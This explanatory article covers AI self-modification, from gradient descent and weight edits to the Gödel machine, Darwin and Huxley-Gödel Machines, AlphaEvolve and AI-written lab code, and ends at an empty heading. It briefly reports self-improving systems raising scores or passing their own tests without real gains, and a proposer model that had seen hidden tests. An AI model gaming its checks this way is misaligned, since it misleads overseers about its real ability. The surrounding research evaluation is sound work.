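# Whether AI systems can modify, compress or merge their own code and weights

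## What a model consists of and what it means for it to change itself

Self-modification means that an AI system makes lasting changes to its own program code, or to the learned numbers that determine what it does. The idea dates back at least to 1947, when Alan Turing spoke of "letting the machine alter its own instructions", a remark quoted at the head of *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026). *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys several types of self-improving software. For most of this history, the software was code that a person could read line by line, but the abilities of today's AI systems depend largely on billions of numbers that no person wrote. Whether such a system can usefully change itself depends a good deal on which part it changes.

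### The parts of an AI system

The smallest complete example of a language model is probably *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It fits the whole model, including the programs that train and run it, into one Python file of 200 lines. A commercial system has the same parts, spread over many files and machines.

The architecture defines the network's computation, including how many layers there are, how wide they are, and what is multiplied by what. The weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers used in that computation. Microgpt has 4,192 of them, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's guide; large models have billions. The inference code loads the weights and carries out the multiplications. The training code is a separate program that produced the weights by repeatedly running the network on training data (for microgpt, 32,000 first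 names) and correcting it. After training, the model can run without the training code or the data.

A chatbot or coding agent also has a scaffold, or harness, which is the ordinary program code around the model. In *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani says the harness includes prompts, tools, rules for what the model gets to see, sandboxes (closed-off environments for running code) and feedback loops. When an agent opens a file or runs a test, the model only produces text requesting the action, and the scaffold carries it out.

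These parts are separable. In September 2026 a university institute in Abu Dhabi released K2 Horizon, six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, and MBZUAI (2026) lists the weights, code, training data and methodology as distinct items in the release. Someone who has only a model's weights can alter the model but cannot repeat the training that produced it.

### A forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The inference code cuts the text into tokens, which are word pieces or, in microgpt, single letters. It turns each token into a list of numbers called its hidden state, which every layer then updates. In a typical language model, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by an MLP block, which works on each token separately. Each block ends in a matrix of weights that writes its result into the hidden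 state. After the last layer, another matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The code picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one.

The network is a function f(θ; x), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights. A forward pass uses θ but does not change it.

Different settings of θ can also compute exactly the same function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this at length. For example, in a network with two hidden units, f(x) = a·g(bx) + c·g(dx), where g is a fixed curve, swapping a with c and b with d changes all four weights but none of the outputs. A changed weight file is therefore not evidence that the model behaves differently, let alone better. To find out, researchers have to run the model, preferably on held-out problems (test problems that played no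 part in making or choosing the change).

### Gradient descent, worked on one weight

Nearly all weights in use come from gradient descent, which works out how each weight affects the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w, which starts at 1, and its forward pass is f(w; x) = wx. The input 2 should give the output 6.

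1. The forward pass gives 1 × 2 = 2.
2. The error, as the squared difference from the target, is (2 − 6)² = 16.
3. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2(wx − 6)x = 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger w would lower the error.
4. The update subtracts the slope times a small step size, here 0.05. The new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.

The output is now 3.6 and the error 5.76. A second step moves the weight to 2.28 and reduces the error to about 2.07, and further steps approach w = 3, where the error is zero. If the step size were 0.3 instead of 0.05, the first step would have moved the weight to 5.8 and raised the error to 31.4.

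Training a real network takes the same four steps, with one slope for each weight. The Daily Compress reports that 1,000 rounds of these steps reduce microgpt's error from about 3.3 to about 2.37. The starting error matches blind guessing among the model's 27 symbols, which gives the natural logarithm of 27, or 3.30.

People chose the example, the measure of error and the step size, and the rule produced the weight of 1.8 from those choices. Because people don't choose the weights directly, it is usually hard to say what any particular weight in a trained model is for. For the same reason, a model has no natural role in its own training beyond being the thing that training changes.

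### Fine-tuning and low-rank edits

Fine-tuning applies the same training procedure to an already trained model, using a smaller, more specific set of examples. It can change every weight, which takes a lot of computation and storage for a large model. Engineers therefore often restrict the change to a low-rank edit, which is built from only a few directions. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 edit to it is the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original, and adding their product to the weight matrix applies the edit. LoRA, the best-known low-rank method, finds the two thin matrices by gradient descent.

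A low-rank change does not have to come from training. Fan and colleagues give a formula for a training-free, rank-one edit that replaces the matrix W with W − αuuᵀW, where u is a direction of length 1 in the hidden state and α is a fraction. The edit reduces the part of W's output along u by the fraction α and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if W has the rows (2, 3) and (4, 5), u is the first coordinate direction and α is one half, the new rows are (1, 1.5) and (4, 5). Once u and α are chosen, the edit takes one line of code. The difficult part is finding a direction that is useful to weaken.

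### Why a conversation leaves the model as it was

When somebody chats with a deployed model, only the inference code and the scaffold are running. The weights stay fixed throughout, and a model in this state is called frozen. It may still seem to learn when a user corrects a mistake, because every forward pass takes the whole conversation as input, so later answers often take the correction into account. But the user has changed only the prompt, and as Fan and colleagues point out, a prompt is gone once the task changes. Some products make the effect last longer by saving notes and adding them to later prompts. *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* (Wang, 2026) describes how an agent can improve at its job in such ways, for example by learning to pick the right tool, without a new model.

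The model also does not see its own weights. The weights process the text but are not part of it, so a model that gives the number in row 17 of its third layer is making it up. A chatbot that announces it has updated its weights has not changed them, because its output is only text. Printing a complete and correct replacement matrix would not change them either, because no program would load it.

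Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, built a program that let a language model read and change the weights of much smaller networks. The program printed each network's weights as rows of numbers, sent them to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, and used a parser to turn lines in the reply, such as "w2[3,17] = 1.25", back into weights. A game-playing network of 13,586 weights took up 62,900 tokens. At the same rate, a language model of 27 billion weights would need about 125 billion tokens, so a model of that size cannot read through all its own weights and has to write code that looks at chosen pieces.

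That gives a fair idea of what somebody would have to grant before a language model could change itself:

- a copy of the weight files, with permission to read and to write;
- a Python session in which code that the model writes can open those files;
- some number of forward passes, to find out what an edited copy does;
- for changes by gradient descent, a training job, with training code, data and graphics processors;
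- a deployment path, meaning permission to put the new file where the old one was serving users.

A model can have some of these without the others. Fan and colleagues gave their model a Python session with up to 200 code runs and 20 forward passes, but blocked gradients, optimizers and network access. The model's edits went into a copy and affected only the test runs it requested, so the running model's own weights did not change during the session. The coding agent in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* had access to all of the weights, training tools and deployment path.

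### Three questions about any change

Reports that an AI "rewrote itself" tend to conflate processes that differ in what changes, who writes the change, and who decides to keep it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) uses a similar scheme, sorting methods by the target of the update, the feedback that guides it, what the next version inherits, and the control that stays outside the system.

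The answers vary independently. A small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens, and two groups worked on fixing this in November 2026. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave its weights to a far larger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which wrote new values for 131,072 weights in two middle layers without using gradients. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports an edit of 4,096 weights in the first three layers, which gradient descent found in nine minutes from 7,111 of the small model's own answers. Both edits changed weights to fix the same fault, but another model wrote the first and an optimizer produced the second. The small model wrote neither, although the second was derived from its answers.

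Systems in which a model writes its own edits also differ in who decides whether to keep them. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter model writes programs that construct low-rank edits to its own weights. An automatic procedure grades each candidate once, on problems hidden from the model, and merges the best one if it beats the current version. Fan and colleagues also had a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own weights, but they let the model make the final decision. In some sessions it relied entirely on its own tests, and in others it received the result of one check on reserved problems before submitting or withdrawing the edit.

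Recursive self-improvement, the usual term for the larger ambition, can mean different things. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, notes that it can mean that a model rewrites its weights directly or, more broadly, that it improves the training pipeline and deployment system that produce a better successor. An online post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AI researchers build other, better AI, from a "hard" version, in which an AI changes itself other than by changing the values of its weights. For instance, it might replace one kind of layer with another while keeping its memories and goals. A model that only edits its own weights, even successfully, would not meet the "hard" definition.

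### Whose self?

The writer Eryk Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), makes the more basic complaint that nobody has said what the "self" is. Salvaggio observes that AI agents run as multiple instances of the same training, that what a system seems able to do depends on where one draws its boundary, and that something has to supply the signal by which it improves. In Tang's *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), for example, a single base model proposes ways for several copies of itself to work together, carries them out and evaluates the results, and fine-tuning on the records then changes the weights. The outcome depends on the copies, an optimizer and the person who designed the loop. Gorbachev, in *Compound Agents Agenda*, grants that most capabilities lie in the weights but still finds it far from clear what an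 agent's self would be.

A definition resolves part of the objection. Two instances running from the same weight file behave alike given the same input and settings, apart from chance in picking tokens. Little is lost by treating them as one system, so an instance that edits a copy of its own file is editing that system. The point about the signal is harder to answer. Fan and colleagues' model worked from graded answers to mathematics problems, and the grades came from an answer key it did not write. A definition cannot remove that dependence, so who decides has to be asked separately.

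Self-modification here means a lasting change that a system brings about in its own code or weights, or in those of its next version. The system is the model together with its scaffold. An agent that rewrites its scaffold qualifies even though its model stays frozen. So does a model that writes the examples for its own fine-tuning, even though gradient descent computes the new weights. GPT-6 Astra's edit of a smaller model does not qualify. Some cases are harder to classify. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Potarazu, 2026) reports that people still set the goals and evaluated the results. Only code that ends up in Claude's own scaffold, or in the training of its successor, would count, and the 80% figure does not separate such code from the rest.

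## Agents that rewrite their own code, from the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides which rewrites to make. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2003 and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had built formulas that refer to themselves. Before each rewrite, the program must prove mathematically that the rewrite raises its expected utility. More recent systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, also edit their own code, but they edit much less of themselves and run tests instead of looking for proofs.

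### How the Gödel machine works

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an ordinary computer with a finite lifetime that runs two programs in parallel. One interacts with the outside world and can use any existing learning method. The other, a proof searcher, looks for useful rewrites of both programs. The designer must supply a utility function u, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, and a set of axioms, the statements from which proofs may start. The axioms describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what resources computation uses, which inputs count as reward, what the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function itself. They also describe the machine's own initial code, which isn't circular because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

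A rewrite then happens as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, each of which builds a proof one line at a time. A technique can add a line only by taking an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording what it reads in memory, so it cannot slip in an invalid step.
2. The technique also writes a candidate program, switchprog, that would replace some or all of the machine's code.
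3. A checking instruction compares the last line of the proof with a fixed pattern, the target theorem: u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t).
4. If the line matches and time t has not yet passed, the machine runs switchprog. Otherwise the search goes on.

By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, a rewrite that passes the check beats waiting for any alternative that the search might produce later, even though the target theorem mentions only one candidate. A machine that does not switch goes on searching, so the value of not switching already includes every better rewrite it would find. Suppose the candidate is worth 10 units of reward, and another hour of search would reduce the reward by 1 unit but find a rewrite worth 15. Then not switching is worth 14, so the target theorem is false for this candidate and a sound proof system will not prove it.

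The machine can replace its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one. In an environment where the best policy is to press one lever forever, it may delete its own proof searcher. "Optimal" is relative to the utility function, axioms and search procedure that the designer chose. The theorem covers only rewrites whose usefulness the machine has proved, and does not guarantee that the machine will find one.

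### What the limits of proof rule out

The most immediate obstacle is the time it takes to find a proof. The initial proof searcher gives each proof technique w a share P(w) of the running time, with larger shares for shorter techniques. If some technique would produce the needed proof in f steps, the search takes at most a constant times f/P(w) steps. Schmidhuber describes this as an optimal order of complexity, because the factor 1/P(w) does not grow with the difficulty of the proof. That factor can still be enormous. A technique of 20 instructions, with ten instructions to choose from for each position, has P(w) = 10⁻²⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps, the search needs on the order of 10²³, which would take about three million years at a billion steps a second. The machine may speed up its own proof searcher, but the original slow searcher must first find a proof that this is worthwhile, though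 that proof may be fairly short.

Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has a given nontrivial property. Roughly speaking, "gives better answers than the present version" is such a property, so no machine can correctly judge every possible rewrite. It is still possible to prove things about particular programs, as engineers do when they verify a sorting routine. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a finite life meets only a limited number of events.

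Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits a Gödel machine. Any consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic, and that a program could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Some of those statements may have the form "this rewrite would help", and the machine must skip such rewrites even if it has unlimited time. One can also construct environments in which the machine never proves any target theorem. But the incompleteness theorem gives no estimate of how many useful rewrites the machine would miss, and a system that does not require proof can still make them.

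The least obvious of these limits concerns successors. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that includes arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true" only if it can already prove S. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it could prove the quoted statement with "0 = 1" as S, and would therefore be able to prove that 0 = 1.

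An agent that acts only after proving that an action is safe has difficulty justifying a faster successor with the same proof system. To conclude that the successor will be safe because it acts only on proofs of safety, the agent must assume that whatever the system proves is true, which the system cannot establish about itself. The agent could instead prove each of the successor's possible actions safe in advance, but then it would have to work through the successor's reasoning itself. It could also choose a successor with weaker axioms, but then every generation can prove less than the one before.

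Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013. An online glossary entry, *tiling agents*, defines a tiling agent as one that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. Schmidhuber answers the worry that later rewrites might be destructive by saying that the proof for the first rewrite has to cover them all. He is right, but the Löbian obstacle limits how often such a proof can exist.

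The obstacle blocks blanket trust in an equally strong successor when that trust must come from a proof, but it does not make self-modification impossible. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced further work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time.

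Agents that rely on tests face a further limit. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats a system's code, its archive of old versions and its rules for making changes as data, which one fixed program could use to simulate the system, given the same models and feedback. Rewriting can therefore make a system faster or better at its tasks, which is nearly all that people usually hope for from self-improvement, but it cannot extend the range of problems that the system could solve in principle with those resources.

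For present-day agents, a problem more basic than any of these theorems is that nobody has axioms from which to derive whether a change to their code will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends heavily on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another.

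Proofs may still be useful for more modest purposes. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifications should carry proofs, so that we can establish properties of a program even if it changes itself. Proving that a rewrite preserves some property is usually much easier than proving that it raises expected utility over the machine's whole life.

### From proofs to tests

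Two systems from 2024 were the first in which agents built on language models changed their own scaffolds. In the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), one agent produces other agents, and the quality of their solutions guides updates to the first. In Gödel Agent, a single system instead both solves the tasks and modifies itself. It does this by monkey patching, or replacing parts of a program while it runs, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), from 2025, can edit its entire Python codebase, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

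Zhang and colleagues object that being good at a system's tasks is not always the same as being good at modifying the system. Their solution was to use coding tasks throughout, on the grounds that changing one's own code is itself a coding task. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one deliberately simple coding agent, which runs on a frozen model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scaffold has a tool for running commands and another that can display or overwrite whole files, but not parts of them. Each of the 80 rounds then goes through the same steps:

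1. A fixed program draws a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the initial agent.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own codebase, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest agents then get another 140.
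5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

In the first step, the program draws agents using the weight w = s × h. The first factor, s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))), rises with the agent's score α, and the second, h = 1/(1 + n), falls with the number n of working children it has. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. Every agent with less than a perfect score has some chance of being picked.

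Zhang and colleagues ran the system separately on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. In SWE-bench, an agent gets a real software repository and a report of a problem, and must change the code to pass tests it does not see. The Verified subset contains tasks that people had checked were solvable. Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages, most of which involve writing a single file. The best agent reached 50.0% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

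The changes behind these numbers are sensible and fairly ordinary. The agents gave themselves a tool that shows selected lines of a file and replaces specific strings. They also began to try a task several times, take earlier attempts into account, and have another model choose the best solution. Some of these changes add to the cost of every run, and the stronger agents were generally more expensive to run than the initial one.

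### What the self-modification added

The experiments also included versions with one part of the system removed or changed. The Polyglot figures here are for the 50 tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Initial agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
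| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change makes all later ones harder, and the system hardly improved. In the successful SWE-bench run, two agents in the line leading to the final one, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

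The most direct test of self-improvement is a version in which the initial agent writes every change, so the agent making changes never gets better at it. This version still gained 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench, and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Most of the rise therefore came from a fixed agent proposing changes and a program testing them. The other 11 and 10 points are the evidence that agents got better at improving themselves. Another sign is that 51.3% of the children in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the initial agent wrote the changes.

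A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000, so some of the difference in results could come from the extra spending. Luck is a less likely explanation, at least for Polyglot, where three full runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished scaffolds with other models. With the scaffold from the SWE-bench run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% with the initial scaffold, and OpenAI's o3-mini went from 23.0% to 33.0%. The scaffold from the Polyglot run, which the search had tested with o3-mini, transferred much less well. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take these results too as a sign that the improvements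 carry over between models, but gains of little more than a percentage point are weak evidence for that.

The language model's weights did not change, and agents could not edit the archive, the rules for choosing parents, the tests or the instructions for o1. An agent could therefore change its own scaffold, but a program written by people decided which changes to keep. All agents ran in sandboxes with time limits. Zhang and colleagues mention rewriting the training code as a future possibility, but leave it out because training a large model costs so much.

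### Choosing agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that agents with high coding scores will also produce good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by using the family trees from finished runs to compare the scores that guided the search with the best score any descendant later reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and 0.383 on Polyglot. For SICA, it was 0.444 and 0.274 on the same benchmarks. At a correlation of 0.285, an agent's own score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

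The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent by its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is the number of tests the clade's members passed divided by the number they took. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its descendants pass 40 of 120, while agent B passes 24 of 60 and its descendants pass 66 of 120. A is the better coder, passing 50% of its own tests to B's 40%. But A's clade passes 70 of 180 tests, or 39%, and B's passes 90 of 180, or 50%, so B is the better choice of parent.

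The system chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible success rate for each clade from the evidence so far and picks the clade with the highest draw. Clades with few results have uncertain rates, so the system sometimes picks them over clades with higher figures. It also decides separately when to create a new agent and when to test an existing one, so it need not run the full set of tests on a child that fails the first nine.

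This measure had correlations of 0.778 and 0.626 with later success. It uses descendants' results to predict descendants' results, so Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant when they calculated it, to reduce the risk of circularity.

The improvement in final scores was smaller. Starting from 40% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, so the top two differed by two tasks. The reduction in processor time is more convincing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 hours on Polyglot, compared with 2,385.

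Wang and colleagues also connect the method to Schmidhuber's design by proving that knowing the true long-run value of every clade would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that searching for proofs uses no resources, every self-modification uses the same amount, tests are repeatable, and only the final agent counts. The original machine had a single run and had to spend part of it searching for proofs, which was most of the difficulty. The clade measure is also only an estimate of the true value, so the optimality theorem does not carry over to the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

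### Making the improvement procedure editable

In 2026, researchers began to let agents change some of the parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept fixed. In the original system, people wrote the mechanism that tells an agent what to improve, and the agent could not alter it. *Hyperagents* (2026) introduces an extended version, DGM-Hyperagents, in which an agent can modify the procedure by which it proposes and applies changes, as well as the code it uses for its tasks. This matters most outside programming. Getting better at reviewing essays, for example, does not make an agent better at editing code, so the original system's assumption that the two skills improve together fails. Letting the agent edit the improvement procedure directly removes the need for that assumption.

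Dream-RSI, another 2026 system, changes its search strategy but not its coding agent. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, it tests new exploration policies in simulations built from records of earlier searches, then uses the improved ones.

A system described as recursive may be able to change only part of itself. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Recuris as a step towards recursive self-improvement. Recuris edits an agent's stored skills and the rules for using them. A fixed "meta-agent" diagnoses failures and writes the edits, and a fixed check on reserved tasks determines whether they are accepted. The edits improved results, for instance raising Claude Opus 5's success rate on a retail customer-service benchmark from 72.4% to 87.9%. But better stored skills don't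 make the meta-agent better at writing the next edit.

### How much the scores prove

Selecting agents by benchmark score tends to inflate the winner's score. If 80 agents each had a 40% chance of solving any task and attempted 60 tasks, the best would score around 55% by luck alone. Real agents' scores vary less than this, because some tasks are easy for all of them and others are impossible. In the SWE-bench experiment, testing leading agents on 140 extra tasks also reduced the role of luck. Still, the Polyglot results seem to show some inflation. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the initial agent scored nearly the same on both.

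Held-out problems give a better estimate of the improvements, which are real but smaller than the headline figures. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent. The agent it developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent rose from 53.2% to 61.4% on the full SWE-bench Verified, which had guided its search, and from 34.8% to 40.1% on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved one more of those 207 tasks than SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people, when both used GPT-5 mini.

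A higher score may not reflect the intended ability. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 received the hidden tests when it proposed improvements, which could have led to changes that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code by hand and found no sign of this. Elsewhere, self-improving systems have raised their scores or kept passing their own tests without getting better at the task.

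SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its value as a measure. OpenAI reached this conclusion in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the gains, since the initial and final agents used the same model. Wang and colleagues addressed the same concern by testing their agent on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, where it scored 27.0% against a previous best of 24.7%.

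Using a newer model seems to have helped about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's whole run of self-modification. With GPT-5 mini, Wang and colleagues' initial agent solved 53.2% of SWE-bench Verified before any self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks to reach 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is rough because the tasks and agents were not identical.

These weaknesses are common in the field. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of those 90, 60% tested the final system on tasks not used in selection, and only 22% tested the results of two or more reruns of the whole process. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the figures were lower, at 45% and 14%. Chen and colleagues describe one better test procedure, REUSE,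 which controls the errors caused by reusing the same tests. In its developers' experiments, the share of changes accepted by mistake fell from as much as 20.7% to zero.

The audit also looked at 26 studies claiming that their systems had become better at making improvements. Of these, 23 reported some relevant comparison, but only 4 gave an earlier and a later version of the improver the same starting system and the same budget. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed initial agent is not a swap test, because the two runs diverge after the first few rounds and cost different amounts. A swap test would give the initial and final agents the same codebase to modify and the same number of attempts, then compare the modified versions on held-out problems.

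## Models that write the code used to train their successors

An AI model can help produce a better successor by speeding up the training code or picking better training data. Its own weights stay frozen, like those of the language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine. This is slower than rewriting a scaffold, because the benefit arrives only when the new model has finished training, but it affects the new model's weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses "recursive self-improvement" in this sense, to mean "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" (quoted by Chan and Huamani, 2026, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

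### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to improve programs whose quality a computer can measure. One of those programs was part of the code that trains Gemini. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the procedure:

1. An engineer marks the parts of a program that may change and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.
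2. AlphaEvolve draws earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt, along with their scores.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and the text to replace it with. The smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many quick suggestions, and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. It can start with cheap tests, so that hopeless versions fail early.
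5. Promising versions go into the database, which also keeps some that differ from the leaders, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too soon.

The routine in Gemini's training code was a matrix-multiplication kernel, a small program that runs directly on an AI chip. The chip's fast memory is too small for whole matrices, so the kernel cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one. The problem is well suited to automatic search because a badly chosen tile size makes the multiplication slow but not wrong, so the evaluator has to do little more than measure the running time. The team collected matrix shapes from real use, used half of them for the search and tested the resulting rule on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average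 and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The 1% saving in training time is much smaller than the 23% kernel speedup because the kernel is only one part of training. If a routine takes up a fraction p of a training run and becomes s times as fast, the run gets shorter by p(1 − 1/s). With s = 1.23, the routine takes about 19% less time. For that to save 1% of the run, the routine must have taken up about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it would take 69 successive savings of that size to halve the training time.

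AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers. It sped up another kernel, used for attention, by 32%, but this was for a model already in use, so it did not make training faster. Novikov and colleagues call the gains for future versions of AlphaEvolve moderate and say that the feedback takes months to arrive. Gemini wrote the changes, but people chose the routines, wrote the evaluators and decided what to deploy.

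Systems from 2026 extend this kind of search to other parts of training. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions BenchEvolver, which turns existing coding problems into harder ones that a computer can still check and that can serve as training data. CurateEvo improves the policy for selecting data, and AI4AI-Bench tests whether agents can design the training algorithm itself. The potential gains are larger than those from a faster kernel, because better data or a better algorithm produces a different model rather than much the same model sooner. But candidates also take much longer to score, because testing a dataset means training a model on it, while timing a kernel takes moments.

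### AI-written code at the laboratories

Companies now use AI throughout their development work, mostly without anything as formal as an evolutionary search. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. Anthropic also reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By September, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. That month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

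None of these figures measures a share of progress. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The two code figures together suggest that most of Claude's code is additional. If an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, of which Claude writes 640, then at most 100 of those 640 lines replace something the engineer would have written before. At least 540 are code that nobody used to write, perhaps because it wasn't worth an engineer's time.

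Even a real increase in researchers' output does not speed up progress by the same factor. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, writes in the personal essay *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training, and that AI-written code mainly affects the algorithms. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, in which case algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor.

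Suppose that algorithms and training compute initially contribute one unit of progress each per year. Doubling the labor raises the contribution of algorithms to √2, or 1.41 units, so total progress rises by about 21%, from 2 units to 2.41. Eight times the labor raises their contribution to 2.83 units and makes total progress 1.9 times as fast.

It is hard to say where Anthropic was between those two cases in mid-2026. METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate this from the eightfold increase in code. Kwa (2026) concludes that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is doubtful if much of the new code is code that nobody used to bother writing.

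### METR's estimate for Anthropic

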